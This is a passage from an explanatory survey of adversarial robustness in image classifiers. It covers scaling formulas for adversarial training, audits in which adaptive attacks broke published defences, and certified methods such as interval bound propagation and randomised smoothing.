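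Clean and robust accuracy have risen together. Between 2020 and 2023, the WideResNet-70-16 gained 13.6 points of robust accuracy and 8 points of clean accuracy. Bunzel uses 95.34% as the clean accuracy of an ordinarily trained network of this type, a figure taken from a related design because nobody had published one for the exact design. Against that baseline, the loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training fell from 10 points to 2. If the conflict between robustness and clean accuracy were inherent in the photographs, as it is in the dataset of Tsipras and colleagues, more training images should not remove it. Much of the loss that earlier experiments measured was therefore due to how networks were learning from limited data.

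Some of the loss in accuracy on clean images may be permanent. The ordinary baseline was trained without synthetic images or a modern recipe, and the best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier in Bunzel's survey scores 99.5%, about six points above the best robust ones on the leaderboard. The gap is 12 points on ImageNet and 21 points on CIFAR-100, which has as many training images as CIFAR-10 but a tenth as many per class. The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 is only 42.66%.

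### A formula for the loss

Bartoldson and colleagues asked how much more the same approach could achieve. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million weights, on synthetic datasets from seven generators. Four generators each supplied datasets of 5, 10, 30, 70 and 100 million images, and the other three supplied up to 30 million. With rare exceptions, each network trained on each image only once. The researchers measured the generators' quality by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images as an image-recognition network represents them. A lower FID is better, and zero means the statistics match exactly. The seven generators' FIDs ranged from 35.54 to 1.65.

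They then fitted a formula for the loss on attacked test images. With some symbols changed to avoid a clash with those above, it is

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\zeta}}{D^{b}} + E\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\xi}$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ the number of training images, and the other letters are constants to fit. The first term is the loss due to having too small a network, and it shrinks as $N$ grows. The second is the loss due to having too few images. The third doesn't shrink with either, so it is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and an infinitely large dataset from that generator. A bad generator makes extra images less useful and also raises this floor. The fitted floor is 0.48 for perfect images and 0.56 for a generator with an FID of 1.76, one of the best available.

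The formula predicted results well for two generators that the researchers had left out of the fit. It did poorly on the worst generator, so they also fitted a more complicated formula to all seven. That formula gave a similar floor of 0.52 for perfect images.

Training takes about $7{,}822 \times N \times D$ arithmetic operations, so we can use the formula to work out how to divide a given amount of computation between a larger network and more images. With good images, both should grow roughly as the square root of the computation, so with a hundred times as much computation, the network and the dataset should each be about ten times as large. By this standard, the 2023 record holder was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. A network with 79 million weights instead of 267 million, trained with the same amount of computation on more images, scored 71.59% instead of 70.69%.

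The best network, which reached 73.71%, had a much larger budget of over 10^21 operations. It trained on 500 million samples, drawn from 300 million different synthetic images, with one real CIFAR-10 image for every seven synthetic ones.

Further progress along this line seems to require far more computation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that, even with an unlimited supply of perfect images, matching people would take about 10^30 operations, roughly a billion times what their best network used. That would take 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024 about 3,000 years. The formula also predicts that accuracy levels off near 90%, however much computation is used.

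Both predictions depend on a very long extrapolation. The formula was fitted to networks that used between about 2 × 10^17 and 2.5 × 10^20 operations, a range of three orders of magnitude, and the estimate for human-level robustness lies almost ten orders beyond that range. All the networks were WideResNets trained with the TRADES loss. The constants may depend on the design, since a transformer trained by Wu and colleagues did slightly better than WideResNet-70-16 after similar training, with a third as many weights. The formula is good evidence that scaling up the same method will bring slow gains over the next few orders of magnitude, but it provides little evidence about what a different method could achieve.

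Debenedetti and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a simpler formula, in which robust accuracy is proportional to a power of training compute. The best-fitting exponent was 0.01. With that exponent, ten times as much compute would multiply accuracy by 1.023, raising it from 60% to 61.4%. Going from 60% to 90% would take about 4 × 10^17 times as much compute. That figure shouldn't be taken literally, because the exponent is rounded. Rounding alone allows values from 0.005 to 0.015, for which the required increase ranges from about 10^35 times down to 10^12 times.

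This formula doesn't cap accuracy, so it would eventually predict more than 100%. It was also fitted to a less favourable set of networks. Debenedetti and colleagues used at most a million synthetic images, whereas Bartoldson and colleagues increased the data with the size of the network and found that accuracy rose faster with compute. Both groups conclude that adding compute without more data helps little.

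Debenedetti and colleagues also had trouble reproducing earlier results. They rebuilt a published recipe with a reported robust accuracy of 63.58%, checked their code and settings against the original, and got 59.92%. That 3.7-point gap is larger than many of the improvements to the record, so some of those improvements may come as much from small training details as from the ideas their papers describe.

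### Errors that people make too

The predicted plateau near 90% could come from a flaw in the formula or from test images that nobody can classify. To find out which, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 of 10,000 test images that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack. Three team members and GPT-4 each tried to label the attacked versions, and the three people also labelled the originals.

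On average, people did 25% worse on the attacked images than on the originals. They gave the official label to about 64% of the attacked images, while GPT-4 did so for 44%. If people had correctly classified all 7,371 images that the network got right, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the plateau in the formula.

The researchers counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the official label, or if one gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the raters agreed on the same wrong answer, because the attack had produced something that looked like another class. The rest no longer clearly showed anything.

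So the budget of 8/255 is too large for a small part of the test set, and no classifier should be expected to score 100%. But the invalid images account for only 28% of the network's errors. The other 1,902 errors, 19% of the whole test set, were on images that passed the validity rule. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%, so most of the gap between them remains.

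The human estimate is rough because it rests on three raters who knew the purpose of the study and on an unchecked assumption about the other 7,371 images. It may also change as networks improve. Bartoldson and colleagues cite a finding by Gaziv and colleagues that attacks fool people more easily when the attacked network is robust. Attacks on a network with 85% robust accuracy might therefore produce more invalid images than attacks on theirs did, and the human score on the attacked images could be lower than 90%. The agreement between the plateau and the human score could easily be a coincidence.

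### Changes that training left out

All of these figures are for changes of up to 8/255 per colour value, the same limit used in training. A network that resists these changes may still fail on others. For example, an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 allows an attacker to change 60 of the colour values in a CIFAR-10 picture by 16/255 each, twice the largest change used in training.

Huang and colleagues tested networks trained against ℓ∞ changes with both budgets, using AutoAttack each time.

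| Network | Synthetic images | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 | none | 55.27% | 62.28% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million | 63.35% | 66.70% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 67.31% | 70.25% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 70.69% | 69.78% |
| Modified WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 71.07% | 68.71% |

Wu and colleagues report that a WideResNet-70-16 trained against ℓ2 changes scores 84.97% when tested against ℓ2 changes. A network of the same size trained against ℓ∞ changes scores 15 points lower on the same test, but still far higher than an ordinary network would, so protection against one type of change carries over to the other to some extent.

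More worryingly, from the third row to the last, robust accuracy rises by almost four points under the ℓ∞ attack but falls by one and a half under the ℓ2 attack. Synthetic images had a similar effect on one ImageNet transformer, raising its ℓ∞ robustness from 51.62% to 54.88% but lowering its ℓ2 robustness from 53.26% to 50.75%, though another network in the same experiment improved on both. A rising leaderboard score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that networks are becoming more robust in general.

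Changes that no norm describes well are another problem. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) notes that leading models are vulnerable to natural changes such as shifting or rotating the picture. A trainer can add any particular kind of change to the training attacks, but there is no complete list of the changes that leave a picture recognisable, so an attacker can look for one the trainer left out.

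### Images far from the training data

The coverage argument predicts a second kind of failure, which can occur even when the allowed changes are the same as in training. If adversarial training corrects the network only near the training images, a test image unlike any of them should be less protected, even when the network classifies the unaltered version correctly.

In *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack* (2019), Huan Zhang, Hongge Chen and colleagues found that an attack was more likely to succeed the farther a test image was from the training images. They measured this distance in the network's internal representation instead of in raw pixels.

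This correlation is not conclusive, because unusual pictures are often hard ones, and a network may be easy to fool on a hard picture wherever the training data lie. A second experiment avoids part of this problem by shifting images away from the training data. Zhang and colleagues multiplied all the pixel values of an MNIST digit by a constant and added a second constant, which makes the digit a little greyer and the background a little lighter. People can still read these digits, and the network still classified them correctly, but it lost much of its resistance to attack. The researchers use the term "blind spots" for regions where valid images exist but the training set has few or none.

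The success of attacks on slightly greyer MNIST digits is the most direct support for the coverage argument among the experiments on adversarial training, because the digit and its meaning stay the same while its position relative to the training data changes. Fragile patterns in the data alone are a harder explanation to defend, since a network that had stopped relying on them should also resist these attacks. The result is weaker evidence about photographs, because a network can become robust on MNIST by thresholding pixel values, and a threshold that suits pure black and white may not suit grey. Zhang and colleagues expect the correlation with distance from the training data to matter for larger datasets, where natural images vary in more ways and a training set leaves more gaps.

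Synthetic images could help by filling such gaps, but they can't cover the whole space. If images varied in 20 independent directions and the space were divided into cells the size of the attack budget, even 300 million images would occupy at most one cell in 4 × 10^15. Robust accuracy rose from 57% to almost 74% while coverage stayed negligible. So the corrections a network learns from one image must apply far beyond that image, and the amount of data needed for robustness depends on how far.

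## Tests of published defences by attackers who know them

MeanSparse, the add-on with the highest AutoAttack score on RobustBench, lost about two points of robust accuracy when researchers adapted an attack to it. Many other defences have lost nearly all the robustness their inventors reported. An adaptive attack has to come after the defence is complete. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, compare it to a final check on test data. If the inventors change the defence in response, they need to test the new version with a new attack.

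A defence that withstands a good adaptive attack may still fail against a better one. Testing it on 10,000 images instead of 100 shows more precisely how often that attack fails, but not whether a different attack would succeed.

### Ten ways to detect adversarial examples

Early attempts to make networks classify adversarial examples correctly mostly failed, so some researchers tried to detect such inputs and reject them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detection methods from the first seven papers on the subject. They considered attackers who didn't know about the detector, attackers who knew how it worked but didn't have the trained version, and attackers who had full access to it.

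Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their inventors believed, even when the attacker did not know about them, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack. One detector, which reads the network's inner layers, caught 99% of adversarial examples from simple attacks. Against the stronger attack, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and also rejected 28% of unaltered images.

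None of the ten detectors withstood an attacker with access to the detector. Five gave no extra robustness, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. On CIFAR-10, the changes needed to fool both the classifier and the detector were still invisible.

Two of the failures give evidence about how adversarial examples differ from natural images. One method relied on the finding that adversarial MNIST digits vary in directions in which natural digits hardly vary. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the border pixels, which are almost always black in natural digits but which standard attacks turn faintly grey. An attacker can leave the border unchanged, and CIFAR-10 images showed no such difference. Another method checked whether the network's internal representation of an image was typical of its class. On CIFAR-10, it rated 80% of adversarial examples as more typical than the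 originals, so if adversarial examples lie off the data manifold, this measure doesn't detect it.

The most successful detector ran the network many times with random parts switched off and rejected images on which the answers varied. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack failed, with the detector still catching 60% of adversarial examples. They worked out why the attack's objective was hard to optimise, replaced it, and succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, however, the attack needed changes about five times as large, and they call the detector the only one of the ten detectors that they didn't completely break.

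The common error was to test against weak attacks or against attackers who didn't know about the defence, often only on MNIST. One weakness of Carlini and Wagner's audit is that they had to rebuild seven of the methods, because the inventors hadn't released their code.

### Obfuscated gradients

By 2018, testing with PGD and similar attacks had become standard, and several new defences appeared to resist them. Athalye and colleagues examined all nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven had what they call obfuscated gradients, meaning that the defence's design makes the gradient useless to an attacker but does not remove the adversarial examples.

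Suppose a defence rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of ten brightness levels before passing it to the network. A tiny change to a value almost never alters the rounded result, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. But moving a value by the permitted eight levels changes the rounded result by ten levels four times out of five, so the network is about as fragile as before. An attacker can find a useful direction by calculating the gradient as if the rounding step weren't there.

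Rounding makes the gradient missing or wrong, which Athalye and colleagues call a shattered gradient. A defence that makes random choices produces a different gradient each time, but an attacker can average the gradients. A defence that runs a long chain of computations can make the gradient vanish or explode. The attacker then has to approximate the chain or rewrite the problem in other variables.

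Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly, each within the threat model its inventors had chosen. The table shows the cases for which they give a comparable claim.

| Defence | Dataset | Claimed accuracy under attack | Accuracy in the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, which turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
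| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Image transformations such as compression and patching | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which cleans the image first | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

Researchers who proposed defences had usually tested them with gradient-based attacks that the defences themselves disabled. The researchers who proposed random resizing had considered an attack that covered many more of the random choices, but dismissed it as computationally impossible. Averaging over a sample of the choices was enough to break the defence.

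Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest an attack is failing for the wrong reason:

- A one-step attack does better than one with many steps, which suggests that the longer attack is getting stuck.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker knows strictly more.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.
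- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient-based attack finds none.
- A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.

The original results for thermometer encoding with adversarial training showed the second sign. White-box attacks left accuracy at 80%, but adversarial examples made against a different network reduced it to 67%. Such signs show that a test was too weak, but a test without them may also be too weak.

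### Thirteen defences with adaptive tests of their own

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defences whose inventors tried an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They audited thirteen defences from leading conferences and found all of them weaker than claimed.

The next table gives seven results on CIFAR-10. The budget was 8/255 or very close to it, except for the diverse ensemble, where it was 0.01.

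| Defence | Claimed accuracy under attack | Accuracy in the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping only the largest values in each layer, with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Several networks combined through an error-correcting code | 57% | under 5% |
| Several networks trained to disagree on wrong classes | 48.4% | 0% |
| A new training loss | 24% | under 0.5% |
| Blending the input with other images | about 57% | 43.9% |
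| A standard classifier with adversarially trained detectors | 30% | 11% |
| A classifier made of those detectors alone | 55% | 37% |

Most of the inventors had tested their defences with weak adaptive attacks. Many had reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. The networks trained to disagree with one another had been tested only with ten-step attacks. When Tramèr and colleagues took larger steps and ran the attack until it stopped improving, accuracy fell from 48% to 10%. Repeated runs and a different kind of attack then reduced it to zero.

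The inventors' test of the error-correcting code showed nearly 40% accuracy against an attacker who could change each value by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. That result couldn't be right, because such an attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, and no classifier can then get more than about 10% right on ten equally common classes. The inventors had pointed to the declining accuracy as evidence that the defence wasn't hiding its gradients.

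Tramèr and colleagues initially expected the adversarially trained detectors to withstand their attack, because the design was simple and its inventors had tested it carefully. But the inventors' attack on the combined system wasted much of its budget by trying to raise the scores of all the wrong detectors at once, when fooling one would have been enough. Tramèr and colleagues targeted one wrong class at a time. They believe the remaining 11% and 37% are close to the true values, because more steps and restarts lowered them by only about one further point, but they acknowledge that they have not proved this.

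Several of these defences made adversarial training less effective. In the earlier audit, adversarial training with thermometer encoding kept 30% accuracy under attack, while adversarial training alone kept 47%. Keeping only the largest values in each layer reduced an adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack almost to zero. If a defence hides the gradient, the attack used in training can't find the network's weak points either, so the network never learns to correct them.

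### Cleaning the input first

Purification changes the input before classification to try to remove whatever the attacker added. If adversarial examples lie off the data manifold, moving an image back onto the manifold should make it harmless.

PixelDefend replaces each input image with a nearby one to which a generative model assigns a higher probability. Its inventors thought an attack on the whole process impractical because the gradient vanishes over its many steps. Athalye and colleagues attacked it using an approximate gradient and reduced accuracy to 9%. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network gave no extra robustness.

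Defense-GAN replaces an MNIST digit with a similar one that its generator can produce. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's own outputs. A perfect replacement step would return these unchanged, so the principle behind the defence gives no protection against them. Their practical attack succeeded only 45% of the time because the real replacement step is imperfect and altered some of the examples.

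A third method, ME-Net, randomly deletes pixels and fills in the picture from the rest. Tramèr and colleagues reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 35% to 15% with an attack that averaged over the random deletions. When they removed the repair step and attacked the classifier alone, they couldn't get its accuracy below 10%. Most of the remaining robustness therefore seems to come from training on damaged pictures rather than from repairing attacked ones.

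Purifiers built on diffusion models combine two of these difficulties, because they add random noise and then remove it over many steps. A high score under a standard attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness for them too. A convincing test would have to average over the noise and find a usable gradient through all the steps.

### The multi-resolution ensemble

In *Ensemble everything everywhere* (August 2024), Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported robustness close to the CIFAR-10 record without any adversarial training. Their network receives four copies of each picture at once, 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels wide, all with random noise, shifts and colour changes. They also trained a simple classifier on each inner layer, because they had found that when an attack changes the last layer's output from "dog" to "car", classifiers on the earlier layers usually still output "dog".

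Fort and Lakshminarayanan designed a rule called CrossMax to combine these answers without letting one badly fooled classifier determine the result. Suppose two classifiers give "dog" a score of 5 and "car" 0, while a third, which the attacker has fooled, gives "dog" 0 and "car" 30. The plain averages are 3.3 for "dog" and 10 for "car". CrossMax first shifts each classifier's scores so that its highest is zero, then shifts each class's scores so that the highest across the classifiers is zero. One version then takes the middle score for each class, which gives "dog" 0 and "car" −5, so the answer is still "dog". For the inner layers, they used the third-highest score instead.

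Their best models without adversarial training combined three such networks and scored about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under a version of AutoAttack meant for randomised defences. Light adversarial training raised these figures to about 78% and 51%, roughly four and nine points above the leaderboard records at the time. The CIFAR-10 tests used only 128 images, so the standard error was about four points. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also found that attacks on their model produced interpretable changes, such as features of the target class. They propose that models with this property will generally be robust.

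In November 2024, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues published their audit, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. As a positive control for the original test, they first modified the network's last layer to guarantee that every image had an adversarial example nearby, then ran the original attack. It found one only 60% of the time. They also plotted the loss around an image and found it full of spikes. Most of the spikes came from the randomness, and CrossMax hid the gradient further.

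They then trained the defence with its public code and attacked 100 test images. The table shows accuracy as they strengthened the attack.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with many steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy without CrossMax, tested on the full defence | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, averaged over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
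| The same, with further tuning | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of two separate adaptive attacks | 10.9% | 13.6% |

These are the corrected figures. The first version of the audit reported almost no remaining robustness because of a programming error, which Fort (2025) found and describes in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. The attack ran in up to 20 stages, and each stage measured its limit of 8/255 from the previous stage's output instead of the original picture. The change was about 30/255 by the fourth stage and could reach 160/255 by the twentieth. The auditors acknowledged the mistake in December and began using a separate program to check the finished images against the originals.

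Fort maintains that the defence is meaningfully robust. In his own tests with the correct limit, a stronger model that used all 54 inner layers kept more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100. This preliminary figure is less than half of the original 48%, but it is compatible with the audit's 13.6% because the models and attacks differ. The larger combined models behind the highest claims aren't public, so Zhang and colleagues couldn't test them.

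Fort also argues that some successful attacks shouldn't count because they change what people see. When he showed a lecture audience two attacked pictures with a short list of possible answers, they chose the same wrong labels as the model, "road" for a house and "mountain" for the sea. Two pictures are too few to show how often this happens. In Bartoldson and colleagues' study of a different network, about 7% of the attacked CIFAR-10 test images no longer fitted their labels. A similar share here would be too small to explain the fall from 62% to 11%.

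Zhang and colleagues conclude from the case that interpretable changes are not a reliable sign of robustness. ME-Net's classifier also had interpretable gradients but was only slightly robust.

### How far the audits can be generalised

The auditors' selection rules give little reason to suspect that they made defences look worse as a group by choosing those that seemed easy to break. Carlini and Wagner took the earliest papers on detection, and Athalye and colleagues took every eligible paper from one conference. Tramèr and colleagues chose for variety and reported on every defence they had chosen, whatever the result. But they selected one because it destroyed gradients on purpose and another partly because similar methods had failed, so the failure of all thirteen doesn't give a failure rate for defences in general.

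Publication probably introduces a stronger bias. A paper that reports high robustness is more likely to be published than one that reports low robustness, and a weak attack can easily produce a high figure by accident. Published figures would then be too high on average even if every inventor were careful and honest.

The audits' own results are easier to trust, because anyone can run the altered images through the original defence and measure how much the images were changed. Tramèr and colleagues offered to share their code or adversarial examples with the inventors of all thirteen defences. Twelve groups replied, and all of them accepted that the attacks worked. A better version of a broken defence might still help, so the audits don't show that the underlying ideas are worthless. The audits also provide little evidence about why networks are brittle, because many of the broken defences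 had only made the weak points harder to find.

Adversarial training is the main defence without a proof that has held up against such attacks. The two ICLR defences that didn't obfuscate gradients were both forms of it, and Athalye and colleagues couldn't disprove the claims for either. One was weak to begin with, with 15% accuracy at about half the usual perturbation budget. The other was the method of Mądry and colleagues, and AutoAttack later lowered the reported accuracy of their public network by only three percentage points.

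## Defences that come with a proof

Robust accuracy measured by attack is always provisional because a stronger attack may lower it, whereas a certificate is a proof that covers every allowed change to one input. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example that shows why such proofs are useful even for small networks. The PGD attack, run with 200 steps and ten random restarts, failed to change a network's answer for a handwritten 8, but an exhaustive search found an allowed change that made the network answer 2.

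### One input at a time

A certificate for a CIFAR-10 photograph at ε = 8/255 covers every image that an attacker could reach from it. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly and for which someone has computed a certificate. The true robust accuracy lies between two measurable figures:

$$\text{certified accuracy} \le \text{robust accuracy} \le \text{accuracy under attack}$$

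If an image has no certificate and no attack has succeeded on it, we don't know whether the model is robust there.

A certificate for one photograph doesn't cover any other. If a model has a certified accuracy of 40% on 10,000 test images, we can expect it to be provably right on roughly 39% to 41% of new images from the same source. But this is a statistical estimate, and it may be wrong for images unlike the test set. A user can also compute a certificate for each new image, which would show that small changes can't alter the answer, but not that the answer is correct. Certificates for the whole test set would settle the network's behaviour in 10,000 of the about 10^3,699 cubes in the coverage argument.

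### Carrying intervals through a network

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes the lowest and highest value that each unit in a network could take under any allowed change, one layer at a time. A typical layer multiplies its inputs by weights $W$ and adds constants $b$. If the input intervals have centres $\mu$ and half-widths $r$, the output intervals have

$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

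where $|W|$ contains the same weights with their minus signs removed. Many networks then apply a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, and IBP does the same to both ends of each interval.

Suppose a network has two inputs, $x_1 = 0.5$ and $x_2 = 0.3$, and an attacker can change each by 0.1.

1. The inputs lie in the intervals [0.4, 0.6] and [0.2, 0.4].
2. The first layer computes $a = x_1 + x_2$ and $b = x_1 - x_2$. Their centres are 0.8 and 0.2, and both half-widths are 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2.
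3. So $a$ lies in [0.6, 1.0] and $b$ in [0.0, 0.4]. Neither can be negative, so the ReLU changes nothing.
4. The correct class leads the other class by $a - b - 0.3$. According to the intervals, this lead could be as low as 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.3 = −0.1.

A negative lead would mean a wrong answer, so IBP gives no certificate. Yet the network is robust here, because $a - b$ equals $2x_2$, which makes the lead $2x_2 - 0.3$, and this is never below 0.1. The lowest value of $a$ requires $x_1 = 0.4$, the highest value of $b$ requires $x_1 = 0.6$, and no input satisfies both. IBP combines them anyway because it keeps only the two intervals, not how $a$ and $b$ depend on the same inputs. IBP can certify this network for changes below 0.075, half the true limit of 0.15.

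The error compounds with depth. If the network repeated this layer, and the attacker's budget were small enough that no interval reached zero, the true ranges would double every two layers, while the computed intervals would quadruple. After ten layers, the intervals would be 32 times too wide.

### Linear bounds and splitting into cases

A linear relaxation keeps more information than an interval. For each unit, it stores a lower and an upper bound that are weighted sums of the inputs. In the example, both bounds are $x_1 + x_2$ for one unit and $x_1 - x_2$ for the other, so subtracting one unit from the other cancels $x_1$ and gives the exact range.

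Errors remain at any ReLU whose input $z$ could be negative or positive. If $z$ lies between −1 and 1, the output is zero up to $z = 0$ and then equals $z$. No single straight line fits this, so the relaxation uses one line below the curve and another, $(z+1)/2$, above it. At $z = 0$, the upper line gives 0.5 although the true output is 0. Such gaps can add up across units and layers.

Branch-and-bound removes a gap by treating $z \le 0$ and $z \ge 0$ as separate cases, because the ReLU is a straight line in each. The verifier (the program that searches for a proof) computes new bounds for both cases, drops any case where the lead is certain to be positive, and splits the others at another unit. If it finishes, its answer is exact. But each split can double the number of cases, so 30 undecided units could produce over a billion. Exact verification is NP-hard, so no known algorithm avoids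 this kind of growth in the worst case.

This is a serious obstacle for adversarially trained networks. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) tested such networks with α,β-CROWN, a verifier that combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound. One seven-layer CIFAR-10 network kept 41.99% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, but the verifier certified none of the first ten images within its 1,000-second limit.

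### Training a network to be provable

Researchers therefore train networks to be easy to certify. IBP training computes the worst scores the intervals allow, the lowest for the correct class and the highest for every other class, and adjusts the weights so that the network would be right even with these scores. The intervals are very loose at first, so Gowal and colleagues raised ε slowly from zero, and training changed the network until the intervals were tight. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the intervals alone certified 31.56% of the test images, and a solver that aims for exact answers but needs far more computation certified 32.04%.

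Surprisingly, training with tighter linear bounds consistently gives worse results. Melis and colleagues cite Jovanović and colleagues, who attribute this to tighter bounds making the training objective less smooth and harder to optimise.

The best recent methods combine IBP with adversarial training. Melis and colleagues use an adversarially trained teacher network and a student network of the same design. They train the student on the interval loss, and also train its outputs on attacked images to match the teacher's outputs on the clean versions.

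| CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Teacher | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| 2/255 | Student | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| 8/255 | Teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| 8/255 | Student | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

At 8/255, the student's true robust accuracy is between 35.84% and 36.69%, so AutoAttack can have missed adversarial examples for fewer than 1% of test images. This is good evidence that the attack is thorough on networks of this type. It doesn't apply to the teacher, because training made the student unusually easy to analyse. Making the student provable also lowered its clean accuracy by 20 points.

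Another approach is to limit the whole network's Lipschitz constant. An ℓ2 certificate then follows directly from the correct class's lead over the other classes. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a limit for the network, but this limit is often far too high. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids most of this error by using orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect their inputs without changing their lengths. The product then stays at 1 however many layers the network has. The paper reports training such networks with up to two billion weights.

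### A vote among noisy copies

Bound propagation and Lipschitz limits require an analysis of every layer. Randomised smoothing needs only the network's answers, so it works with a network of any size or design. The smoothed classifier works as follows:

1. Make many copies of the input and add fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each.
2. Run an ordinary network, the base classifier, on every copy.
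3. Give the answer that occurs most often.

The certificate covers the result of the vote, not the base classifier. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved how far an attacker must move the input $x$ to change that result. Let $p$ be the probability that the base classifier assigns a noisy copy of $x$ to the winning class, and suppose $p > 1/2$.

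1. An attacker who adds a change $\delta$ to the input shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$. The old and new clouds overlap, so the vote can change only gradually.
2. The guarantee must hold for every base classifier with the same $p$, including the least favourable one. That classifier would give wrong answers exactly where the shift makes noisy copies relatively more common. For Gaussian noise, these are the points farthest out in the direction of $\delta$, so its decision boundary is flat and at right angles to $\delta$.
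3. A flat boundary that leaves a share $p$ of the original cloud on the correct side lies at a distance of $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from $x$, where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a point and $\Phi^{-1}$ reverses it.
4. The shift brings the centre of the cloud closer to that boundary by $\|\delta\|_2$, the length of the change. The winning class then still gets at least a share $\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \|\delta\|_2/\sigma\right)$ of the votes. This is more than half as long as $\|\delta\|_2$ is less than

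$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

For σ = 0.5 and $p$ = 0.99, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 2.33 and the certified radius is about 1.16. After a change of length 0.5, the winning class still has at least 91% of the votes, and after a change of length 1 at least 63%. Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from $p$ alone.

Ford and colleagues used the same formula to estimate the distance from an image to an ordinary network's nearest error, and the estimate was sometimes far too high. For the smoothed classifier, the formula gives a guaranteed minimum distance, because a flat boundary is the worst case.

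The theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier, so that classifier can include a diffusion model. *Beyond Classification* (2025) describes a common version that adds noise to the image, removes it with a ready-made diffusion model, and passes the result to a ready-made classifier. Many purification defences use the same parts, but researchers could only test them with attacks. The proof becomes possible when the classifier's predictions are put to a vote over random noise with a known distribution.

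### What smoothing costs

Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to find a lower bound for $p$, with at most a 0.1% chance that the certificate is wrong. If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound is about 0.989, and the radius in the example falls only from 1.16 to 1.15. The number of copies matters more for large radii. When σ = 0.5 and every copy agrees, the largest radius that can be certified is 0.75 with 100 copies and 1.9 with 100,000.

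Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds on a graphics card of the time. An answer without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the classifier abstained in 12% of cases because the vote was too close. An attacker can also force abstentions by moving the image almost to the edge of the certified radius, where the vote may be nearly tied.

The base classifier has to recognise very noisy pictures, so the researchers trained it on them. More noise allows a larger radius but hides more of the image. The table shows this for the ImageNet classifiers of Cohen and colleagues, with each ℓ2 radius listed beside the noise level that worked best for it:

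| Noise level σ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% at radius 0.5 |
| 0.50 | 57% | 37% at radius 1, 19% at radius 2 |
| 1.00 | 44% | 12% at radius 3 |

### Small changes to every pixel

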